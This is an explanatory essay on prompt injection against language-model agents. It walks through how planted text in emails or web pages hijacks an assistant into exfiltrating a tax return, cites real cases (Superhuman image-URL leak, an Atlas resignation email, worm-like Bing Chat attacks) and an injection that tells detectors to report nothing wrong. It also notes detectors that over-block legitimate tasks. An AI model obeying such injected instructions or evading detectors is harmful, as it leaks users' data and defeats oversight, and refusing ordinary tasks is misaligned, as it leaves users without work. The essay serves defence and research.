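# Why training a model to resist prompt injection is not enough on its own

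## What prompt injection is and what is claimed about defending against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text designed to make the model act for the attacker instead of the user, and places it in material the model will process, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or the output of another program. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) observes that even a plain text file will do. Microsoft also notes that prompt injection ranks first on the 2025 list of risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation.

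Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and add other models to detect them. Both measures make attacks fail more often, but people disagree about whether a system's safety should depend on them. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing how a system turns text into actions.

### How an agent turns text into actions

A language model on its own only produces text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An agent is a language model that code connects to tools, so some of its output triggers actions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of OpenAI's programming agent Codex as a loop that takes user input and has the model generate either a tool call or a reply.

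The example throughout is an email assistant with three tools, which read incoming mail, search the user's files and send messages. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail. The program combines the developer's instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into a single sequence. The model continues the sequence with a line in an agreed format that names the mail-reading tool. This line has no effect until the program parses it and runs the matching function under the user's account. The program then appends the text of the unread messages to the same sequence and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies to the user without making another tool call. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for such agents, includes tasks that take up to 18 calls.

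By the second pass, the sequence contains text from the developer, the user, and anyone who has written to the user. Text from this last group is untrusted content, meaning anything the model reads that may have been written by someone other than the user or the operator (whoever runs the assistant). The model computes its next token from the whole sequence, and current models do not reliably distinguish the instructions in it from the data.

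### An injected message, step by step

One of the unread messages is from a stranger, and most of it is a dull note about an invoice. Further down, perhaps in white letters on a white background, the stranger has written to the assistant that the summary also requires finding last year's tax return and mailing it to a certain address.

The mail-reading tool returns this passage along with everything else. If the model treats it as a request, it next outputs a call to the file-search tool. The program runs the search and appends the tax return to the sequence. The model then outputs a call to the sending tool with the stranger's address, and the program sends the message. Finally, the model writes the summary the user asked for, which need not mention any of this.

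A model is hijacked when it carries out an injected instruction. The stranger needed only an email address to do this. Every call the model made was well formed, the user's account had permission to make it, and the code ran as written.

The scenario is close to what companies describe in their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses forwarded tax documents as its hypothetical case for a browser agent, then shows a working attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found in testing. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Outside testing, Willison (2026) records a case from January 2026 in the email product Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one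 untrusted message made the assistant pass the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's online form. The assistant did not need a sending tool, because the product would load images from a Google domain, and a request for an "image" at the right address delivered the stolen text to the form.

An injection's effects depend on which tools the model can use. Without the sending tool or side channels like Superhuman's, the stranger's passage can still distort the summary but can't leak the tax return.

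### Who attacks whom

The examples that gave the attack its name were simpler, because the person typing was also the attacker. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, could be made to follow an instruction inside the text it was asked to translate, instead of translating it. Adding a warning about such tricks to the prompt did not help. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" the following day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

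Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the input to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in an April 2023 update he called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Four days after coining the name, he had already written in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

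In direct prompt injection, the kind Goodside demonstrated, the user attacks the operator. Within days, this happened to a recruitment startup that had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers got the bot to recite its instructions and threaten the president.

In indirect prompt injection, the injected text comes from somebody other than the user, and the user becomes the victim. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They steered Microsoft's Bing Chat with invisible text on an open web page. They also built a mock email client, much like the assistant above, that could read mail, look up the address book and send messages. A planted email made it forward the injection to the user's contacts, and any assistant that read the forwarded email could then spread it further.

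Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the words interchangeably. In jailbreaking, a user tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. The harm falls on whoever the output endangers, and on the developer's reputation. Willison (2024) complained about the confusion between the terms. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a blog post, reproduces his definition, under which prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. Ho, however, uses "jailbreak" for direct attacks in general in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, an article for Microsoft. An attacker can also combine the two. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the conversation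 when a user typed in a jailbreak, but complied when it read one on a web page.

The distinction matters when judging a defence because a model can be good at refusing dangerous requests and still be easy to hijack. Sending a tax return is an ordinary task for an email assistant, and is harmful only when the request comes from an attacker. Refusal may help when the request itself looks alarming. In their 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections seldom worked when the goal was as conspicuous as emailing an authentication code. But a competent attacker will avoid conspicuous goals where possible. From here on, "prompt injection" on its own means indirect prompt injection.

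### Two kinds of defence

Defences differ in what they can guarantee. A statistical mitigation makes an injection less likely to work but does not rule it out. Training is a mitigation of this kind. The developer of the email assistant can show the model many messages with planted instructions and reward it for finishing the summary and ignoring those instructions. The stranger's passage will then fail more often, but nobody can guarantee that it, or a reworded version of it, will fail.

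A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. The email assistant's sending tool could check each recipient against a list of addresses the user has approved and refuse all others. If the stranger is not on the list, the tax return does not reach the stranger by that route, however persuasive the passage was. Microsoft makes the same distinction, using the terms "probabilistic" and "deterministic". In Outlook, for instance, its Copilot assistant may draft a message, but the user must approve and send it.

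Microsoft's definition attributes the uncertainty of probabilistic defences to randomness in the system, such as the step in which the software picks a token. Removing that randomness does not turn a trained model into a deterministic control. Greshake and colleagues' attacks on their mock applications worked at a sampling temperature of 0, a setting meant to make the model give the same output for the same input. The uncertainty that matters is which of the countless possible texts will get through, and an attacker can search for one.

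Deterministic controls guarantee only what their rules cover. A hijacked assistant with a list of approved recipients can still send the tax return to the wrong colleague or leave an urgent message out of the summary. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, has a similar limit. It restricts the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but according to the OpenAI help page that Willison quotes, injections can still appear in what ChatGPT processes and affect the accuracy of its answers.

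### Attack success rate and utility

Two numbers describe how well a defended agent performs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested cases in which the agent carries out the injected task. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes.

AgentDojo illustrates how such numbers are calculated. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and paired them with attackers' goals. The office setting has 40 user tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases, and the four settings together make 629. An ASR of 8% over the full set therefore means about 50 successful attacks. Code determines whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the state of the simulated accounts afterwards. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether an email was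 sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

They measure utility with and without attacks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker asked for.

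An ASR means little without a utility figure, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail has an ASR of zero but is useless. Real defences can also make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of PIGuard, a detector that filters out suspected injections, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of injection texts succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases without the detector and in none with it. But the detector also reduced utility in the absence of attacks from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent lost nearly two in five of the tasks it used to finish.

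The loss can also appear only during an attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which an agent protected by another detector, PromptGuard, completed the user's real task 16.19% of the time under one attack. PromptGuard discards whatever it flags, including information the agent needs for the task. In the email assistant example, it would discard the invoice along with the passage about the tax return.

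Poor utility can also make the attack success rate (ASR) misleadingly low. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A model that cannot search the files and send a message will look resistant to an injection that asks it to do both.

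### The two claims

The first claim is that a model cannot be the sole control against attacks on itself. Willison (2022) used an early version as the title of a post, "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI", published within a week of naming prompt injection. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published an official version in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that designers should therefore concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

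The other claim is that partial mitigations are still worth deploying. OpenAI makes this claim about its own training. It thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but expects training and the safeguards around it to materially reduce real-world risk. There is some evidence of progress. In June 2026 Willison wrote about a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his AI assistant by sending it email. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines in its prompt forbidding it to reveal credentials or run commands based on an email. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison took this as a sign that the AI labs' training makes such attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

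He can hold both opinions because the claim about control is only about resistance as the "sole" control, in a system where nothing else protects the user's tax return from a stranger's email. David C likewise covers techniques that make injection harder, while warning readers against products that claim to "stop" it. If a trained model can send only through a tool that accepts approved recipients, neither claim is a reason to remove the training. The training makes hijacking rarer and offers some protection against the falsified summary, which the list of recipients cannot prevent. If the list is removed and the training is kept, the system conflicts only with the claim about sole control.

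## Deciding whether a model can count as a security control

A security control is a component that people rely on to enforce a rule against an attacker who knows how the component works. In the email assistant, the list of approved recipients could be a security control. The model is a less clear case if only its training stops it from sending the user's tax return to a stranger. Computer security has had a test for such components since 1972.

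### The reference monitor

The test comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and, in many cases, run their own programs on them. A hostile user could write a program to get around the computer's protections. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, found that no commercial system could withstand such a user. The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a table of what each user or program may do to each object, such as read a file or write to it.

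Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. The system must invoke it at every access, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must be tamper-proof. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing it works.

Anderson applied these conditions to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But input and output went through GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse fully. It was also not safe from tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

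If the email assistant's only protection is a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the condition that the model comes closest to meeting is that a control must always be invoked. Every tool call begins as model output, so no message is sent without the model running. But no step in the program checks the recipient against what the user authorised, and training only makes some outputs less likely.

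The model is also far too large to verify. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has about eight billion parameters. The main difficulty, though, is that nobody wrote these parameters or knows how to express "take instructions only from the user" as a provable property of them. With enough time, someone could work out what each instruction in GCOS III was for, because engineers wrote it.

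Testing does not fill this gap. Anderson concluded that when a "tiger team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) fails, the system's security is unknown. By that standard, the 6,000 failed emails in Irarrázaval's challenge are evidence that the assistant is hard to attack, but not proof that no email would work.

### How the attacker's text enters the check

An email cannot change a model's parameters, so in one sense the model is as hard to tamper with as any other file on a guarded server. But the parameters do not decide anything on their own. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list with information from the tokens before it. This step is attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*,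 write the update at the point where the model is about to choose its next token as two sums:

new state = Σ αⱼvⱼ over trusted tokens + Σ αⱼvⱼ over untrusted tokens

Here vⱼ is what token j contributes and αⱼ is the weight it receives. One sum covers the developer's and user's tokens, and the other covers the tokens in the stranger's email. The weights also depend on the tokens, so the stranger's wording affects how much influence the email has. A model that gave untrusted tokens no weight would be safe from them, but it could not summarise the email.

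The model therefore uses the stranger's passage to decide whether to obey it, which is how the model fails the condition about tampering.

A component can take input from an attacker and still count as a security control. A recipient list, for example, checks an address that the attacker chose. The address either matches an entry or doesn't, and a programmer can confirm this for every possible address by reading a few lines of code. But an attacker's text can change a model's internal state in more ways than anyone can list.

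The case against relying on the model can be set out as follows:

1. A component is a security control only if someone can establish that it enforces its rule whatever an attacker submits.
2. An agent's model computes its next action from a sequence that includes the attacker's text.
3. Nothing in the model's architecture prevents that text from influencing whether the model acts on it as an instruction.
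4. Training and testing cover a finite number of texts, and nobody can infer from them how the model will respond to all the others.

Conclusion: trained resistance to prompt injection is not a security control, and a system with no other barrier has no security control against it.

### Fallible people and faulty code

The standard in premise 1 is demanding. Willison (2022) defends it in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, arguing that a solution that works 99% of the time is no good in security because attackers will look for the other 1% and find it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) similarly argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that an attack success rate of only 5% is little comfort when a single success can leak credentials.

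Organisations rely on people to approve payments and release documents, even though people can be fooled. If only a component with a guarantee could count as a control, the Outlook user who approves each message that Copilot drafts would not count as one either. So premise 1 fails as a definition of everything that security engineers call a control.

It does not show that a model can replace the person who approves a message. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, points out that people pause or escalate when something looks unusual, while an agent can complete an unintended action before anyone intervenes. The person can also check the recipient and attachment without reading the stranger's passage. A trick that fools one person may fail on the next, but it is likely to work on every copy of the same model.

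AWS warns that people who must approve every action start approving by reflex, and recommends reserving their attention for decisions with serious consequences. Sensible organisations limit the damage a deceived clerk can do, which is a good reason to put similar limits on a model.

Deterministic controls can fail too, because ordinary code has bugs, so "deterministic" does not mean "secure". But a known flaw in code is easier to fix completely than one in a model. Willison observes that when a programmer's mistake lets an SQL injection through, the fix is obvious and certain to work. If the email assistant's code compares only the first half of each address with its list, a programmer can correct the comparison for every address at once. A developer who retrains the model on the passage that hijacked it has dealt with that passage and probably some similar ones, but cannot say which other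 passages can still hijack it.

A third objection comes from physical engineering. In September 2025 the *Economist* argued that builders of software based on language models should think in terms of tolerances and redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they could not be sure of their materials. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agreed. The argument supports using several defences together, but it does not provide a safety margin for any one of them, because attackers, unlike traffic on a bridge, search for the weakest point.

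### Why a parameterised query has no counterpart in a model

SQL injection shows what meeting premise 1 looks like. Suppose a website lets Ana search her mail by sender, and a careless program pastes whatever she types into a database command:

```
"SELECT body FROM messages WHERE owner = 'ana' AND sender = '" + typed + "'"
```

If someone types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns everybody's mail. A parameterised query leaves a gap instead:

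```
db.execute("SELECT body FROM messages WHERE owner = 'ana' AND sender = ?", (typed,))
```

The engine works out the structure of the command before the question mark is filled in. It then treats the typed text as a value to compare with the sender column. The same attack now finds nothing, because no sender has that name. No other text can succeed either, because the engine never reads the value as a command.

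David C explains why this remedy does not work for models. In SQL, an instruction is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to favour instructions or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between instructions and data.

In 2022 Willison asked AI companies for an interface with one field for instructions and another for input, each handled independently. He noted that an OpenAI editing interface already had roughly this design but did not protect against prompt injection. Most companies have since added a separate field for the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, but Willison wrote in a 2024 update that it had not proved fully reliable. The model still receives the contents of the separate fields as one sequence.

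The tasks also differ, because the assistant has to understand the stranger's message, while the database does not have to understand the sender's name. If the invoice asks for payment by Friday, a useful summary will include that request. The model must interpret instructions in the mail without carrying them out, and a barrier as strict as the one in SQL would prevent both.

The comparison with SQL injection can therefore mislead developers into waiting for an equivalent fix. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on SQL, and that safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave if developers now build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

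### Marking text by its source

Developers use reserved tokens to mark where the developer's, the user's and a tool's text begins, and they train chat models to treat these parts differently. Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can copy the markers into an email. A program can prevent this by never converting untrusted text into reserved tokens. But even a genuine marker is only another input that the model must learn how to use, so a persuasive enough passage in a correctly marked email may still succeed.

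Some researchers have changed the architecture so that the mark is harder to lose. Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE, which, according to Pant and colleagues, transforms the embeddings of data tokens from the first layer on. Embeddings are the lists of numbers with which the network begins. The word "send" then has one representation in the user's request and another in an email. Because the transformation depends on the source of the text, whoever wrote the email cannot undo it by choosing different words.

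Pant and colleagues describe this as exactly the separation their theorem requires. That seems too generous, because they argue elsewhere that even perfect knowledge of each token's position would not stop untrusted content from entering the computation that selects an action. A perfect label would not stop it either. ASIDE can reliably mark which words came from the email, but training still determines how the model responds to them.

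These designs show that, contrary to a common claim, a model can have trustworthy information about where its text came from. Premise 3 still holds because it concerns the text's influence, which labeling alone does not remove. Pant and colleagues list three options to which their result does not apply: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text with a restricted interface between them, attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from the computation controlling actions, and a policy engine outside the model. The first two limit the model's usefulness as well as the attacker. If an email could not affect an assistant's actions at all, the assistant could not put the invoice's deadline in the user's calendar.

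Interest in such designs follows an old lesson from Anderson's panel, which saw little chance of securing a system after it was built. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) uses the history of cybersecurity to argue that developers should design models for security from the beginning.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can also misuse a program when each of its parts works as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' programs into a form the machine could run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory. The company therefore let the compiler write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler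 passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the records because it had permission to write to that directory.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority. It wrote statistics with the company's permission and debugging output with the user's, but it could not specify which permission applied to which file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, where the user gives the compiler an unforgeable reference that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it, so a user with no right to the billing file has no such reference to give.

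The email assistant is in a similar position because it can open the user's files and the stranger cannot. David C argues that ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but that language models are "inherently confusable".

Hardy's remedies fail for the assistant, which supports this distinction. The compiler's only error was using the wrong authority, which its programmers could correct. It never mistook a file name for a command. A hijacked model has the wrong task, so if it holds separate capabilities for reading the tax return and sending mail, it can combine them as the stranger requested. Switching between authorities fails too, because the hijacked model would control the switching.

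But a system need not be "inherently confusable" just because its model is. David C passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading the stranger's email would then have no access to the tax return, however confused it became. When designers give a model powerful tools, David C advises them to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

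### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several papers claim to prove that no model or filter can stop prompt injection. Their theorems support parts of the argument, but less than their abstracts suggest.

Pant and colleagues define a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same decisions about tools, refusals and memory when two untrusted texts mean the same thing. Encoding a request differently, or adding meaningless characters to it, must not change those decisions. They argue that nothing inside a model with a shared representation for all text can guarantee this.

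Their proof first considers how well anyone could recover the source of a piece of text from the model's internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the best possible guesser has this error rate:

error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the representations of trusted and untrusted text have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. If TV were 0.9, the best possible method of guessing whether text is trusted would be wrong 5% of the time. Common words have the same initial embedding whoever wrote them, so some overlap is certain at that stage. Pant and colleagues assume there is also overlap in the later layers, which matter more because they include context.

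They support that assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sequences of instructions and 300 of user text. The two groups differed most in an early-middle layer and less in the last one measured. But they used maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far two distributions differ and cannot establish that the distributions overlap.

Premise 4 of the proof is that correct behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on other requests. Training covers a finite set, while an attacker can reword or encode the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways. The premise holds as long as training examples are the only evidence. A mathematical proof about the model's parameters could provide the guarantee, but nobody has a method of producing one for a model of this size.

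Pant and colleagues show that training cannot guarantee the property, but this does not support their final conclusion that the model violates it. In their experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attacks, and the injected text changed only details such as the length and wording of the answers. The property is also too weak to define security, because a model that mailed the tax return to the stranger however the request was worded would satisfy it.

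Bhattarai and Vu give a more useful definition. A system separates commands from data if it determines the source of each input through an authenticated channel, can check that source before acting, and never lets data trigger an operation reserved for commands. Their theorem concerns systems that put everything into one stream of tokens and rely only on the content and the model's computation to tell commands from data. They claim that for any such system, some text will make the model treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

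Bhattarai and Vu only sketch a proof, which largely asserts that an attacker can find such a text. The theorem is also weaker than it sounds because it requires only that a harmful tool call have a non-zero probability. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so this is true even after a harmless email. The theorem does not distinguish an attack that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds one time in a trillion. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that they are not claiming every deployment will be compromised or that training never helps.

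The core of their argument is simpler and does not need the theorem. Whether an action is authorised depends on who requested it, and a stranger can use exactly the words the user would have used, such as "Send last year's tax return to this address." Without a reliable record of the source, a model cannot tell the legitimate request from the attack, however well it understands the text.

Other results concern filters placed around a model. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They assign every prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. They want the wrapper to have three properties: it leaves safe prompts unchanged, it makes every prompt safe, and it is continuous, meaning that small changes in a prompt produce small changes in the rewritten version. No wrapper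 can have all three if the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Any path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one must reach the threshold. Because the wrapper is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly at the threshold, which is unsafe by their definition.

Software has checked the mathematics, so any doubt is about how well the theorem fits real defences. It does not cover a detector that blocks a prompt outright, because blocking is a sudden change. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to a model's architecture, output filters and human review. A prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless. In their data, GPT-5-Mini never scored above the threshold of 0.5, so it had no unsafe prompts and the theorem did not apply to it.

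Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that reject prompts in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not and cannot distinguish it from innocent text. The result assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter uses significantly less computation than the model. It also relies on a model constructed for the proof, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived, and it concerns harmful content in general, such as instructions for making a bomb, rather than prompt injection in particular.

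The advice to put controls outside a model is compatible with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside it, because the two concern different kinds of rule. To decide whether a text is harmful, a filter has to understand it, possibly as well as the model does. Enforcing the recipient list only requires comparing addresses. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to construct when harmful output is easy to recognise. That is true of a message to an unapproved address, but not of a summary that leaves out something important.

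### More AI as the remedy

Within days of naming prompt injection, Willison heard proposals to use language models against it. Some suggested classifying incoming text as safe or malicious, others checking the output for signs of an attack, and others putting the developer's instruction last in the prompt. He thought the whole approach was flawed. His favourite counterexample, by Marco Bueno, contained one instruction for the main model and another telling any injection detector to report that nothing was wrong.

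Premises 2 to 4 explain why this can work. A detector that is itself a language model also computes its answer from the attacker's text, and its developers also tested it on a finite set of examples. The attacker now has to get past two models, which may be harder, but nobody can verify either one. Willison also pointed out that a translation tool with such a detector might refuse an ordinary user's request to translate an article about prompt injection, including his own.

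Companies that sell agent software now give similar advice. In 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, published guidance on securing agents as a chapter in an industry eBook (AWS, *Agentic security*). Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes the guidance's central rule: "The model is never the control." The guidance recommends limiting what an agent can retrieve to data its user may see, before anything reaches the model. It also recommends a policy engine that refuses every tool call unless a rule allows it, and describes this as the most critical pattern for securing agents.

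These recommendations protect against different things. Restricting retrieval to the user's permissions would not protect the tax return, because the user is allowed to read it, and so is the assistant acting for the user. A rule on the sending tool would protect it, and Help Net Security singles out this kind of rule as the part that still works when the others fail.

AWS takes the same view in its principles, describing language models as reasoning engines that cannot enforce security. It has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a product that supplies the external controls. But it expects that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some fixed rules, although it thinks some deterministic boundaries will remain for the foreseeable future. If those agents read untrusted content, the argument above applies to them too. An agent that saw only the requested action and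 trusted information about the user would be less exposed, because an attacker could no longer freely send it text.

### No guarantee, but some value

The argument shows that a model's training and test results cannot guarantee its resistance to prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. A model hijacked by one passage in ten and a model hijacked by one in a million both fail Anderson's test, though the difference would matter a great deal to their users.

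Engineers in conventional security also use measures that offer no guarantee. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an attack in which data written to a computer's memory ends up running as code. One defence places parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so that an attacker has to guess or discover where they are. Attackers got around it by making programs leak the addresses, and they found ways past several other defences too. Together, though, the defences made attacks substantially harder.

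Even in 2022, Willison accepted that 95% protection might be good enough for some applications, such as one where a malicious user would only get a strange answer in private. David C adds that resistance can help when more is at stake, because attackers will probably have to refine an injection over several attempts, and operators who record failed tool calls may notice the attack before it succeeds. The email assistant benefits from this only if something outside the model can refuse a call. If the recipient list blocks an attempt to email the tax return to the stranger, the log shows a refusal, whereas without the list the attempt would look like any other message the user sent.

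## What training against injection changes in a model

Training a model against prompt injection changes its parameters but not the program around it. In the email assistant, the aim is to make the model more likely to write the summary than to call the file-search tool. Since 2024, researchers have changed both the training examples and how they score the model's responses, and the best results are now far better than the early ones.

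### Ranking and separating the sources of text

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system in which every instruction runs in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems normally give programs different privileges. OpenAI proposed doing the same for instructions, so that a model defers to the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original hierarchy had three levels, and OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to respect them using synthetic conflicts. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and accounts for the severity of a violation in training.

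A rule for handling conflicts between instructions still leaves the model to decide whether a conflict exists. In the email, the stranger claims that the summary requires last year's tax return. If the model accepts this claim, it has no conflict to resolve.

OpenAI's later open model GPT-OSS-20B was trained to follow the hierarchy. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with five static attacks, which are fixed texts not adjusted to the defence. On average, the attacks succeeded in 47.29% of AgentDojo cases. The researchers had no version of the model without the hierarchy, so the figure does not show how much the training helped.

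*StruQ* (2024) uses ordinary code to put the trusted request in one part of the input and untrusted data in another, and trains the model to follow instructions only from the request. The resulting models resisted a wide class of human-written attacks, but the paper claims only improved resistance to attacks generated by optimisation algorithms.

### One training example, step by step

StruQ's training shows the model the response it should give. *SecAlign* (2024) added a response it should avoid and trained the model to prefer the good one. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) kept this approach and improved the construction of the examples. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, use almost the same construction and print one of their 19,157 examples:

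1. The clean input has two parts. The user asks for a program that finds all the prime numbers in a given range, and the untrusted data gives the range as 4 to 20.
2. Code picks another record from the dataset, which asks for an anagram of "fire", and inserts that request at the beginning or end of the untrusted data. The result is the injected input.
3. The undefended model answers the clean input. Its answer, a short Python program, becomes the desired response.
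4. The undefended model answers the other record on its own. Its answer, "rife", becomes the undesired response.

The model then trains on the injected input, and each step makes the Python program more likely and the anagram less likely.

The model has to learn to resist this injection from the request's position in the input. It cannot learn to do so by recognising dangerous requests, because a request for an anagram is as ordinary as a request to send a tax return.

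To limit side effects, Meta-SecAlign introduced random positions for the injection and desired responses written by the undefended model. If injections always came last, the model could learn to ignore the end of any document. Because it trains on its own responses, the model does not also have to learn someone else's style.

The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs, but *SecAlign* says its method is not a standalone solution. It also suggests a stronger version that would tailor the injections to the model at every training step.

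### The preference loss and SecPO's change to it

Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a general method for training a model to prefer some responses to others. It involves two copies of the model. One copy learns, while the other, the reference, keeps the parameters it had before training. For each example, training minimises the loss −log σ(m), where

m = β log [π(good | injected) / π₀(good | injected)] − β log [π(bad | injected) / π₀(bad | injected)]

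π(good | injected) is the probability that the learning copy assigns to the desired response after reading the injected input, and π₀ is the reference's probability. The first term measures how much training has raised the probability of the desired response, and the second measures the same for the undesired response. The function σ converts m into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the first term grows relative to the second. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the learning copy must stay to the reference.

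To protect utility, training discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model that already worked. But in direct preference optimization (DPO), the reference model also receives the injected input, and because it is undefended, it tends to follow the injection. Chen and colleagues argue that this keeps the trained model close to the behaviour that training should remove.

They therefore worked out how an ideal model would respond. Without an attack, it would behave exactly like the undefended model. With an attack, it would behave as if the injection were absent. Nobody has such a model, but the two requirements together imply that its response to the injected input would match the undefended model's response to the clean input. The developers have the clean input, since they made the injected one from it. SecPO, short for secure preference optimisation, gives that clean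 input to the reference:

m = β log [π(good | injected) / π₀(good | clean)] − β log [π(bad | injected) / π₀(bad | clean)]

Training still ties the learning copy to the undefended model, but now to its behaviour when nobody is attacking.

For any single example, the two losses adjust the parameters in the same direction but with different strength. The strength is proportional to σ(−m), so it falls as m rises. Suppose an injection shifts the reference model's preference towards the bad response by 50 in log-probability. With β at 0.1, SecPO's m is then 5 lower than DPO's. When DPO's m reaches 5, its adjustments have shrunk to 0.7% of full strength, while SecPO's m is 0 and its adjustments are still at 50%. DPO therefore almost stops using the examples in which the injection had the most influence, while SecPO continues to use them.

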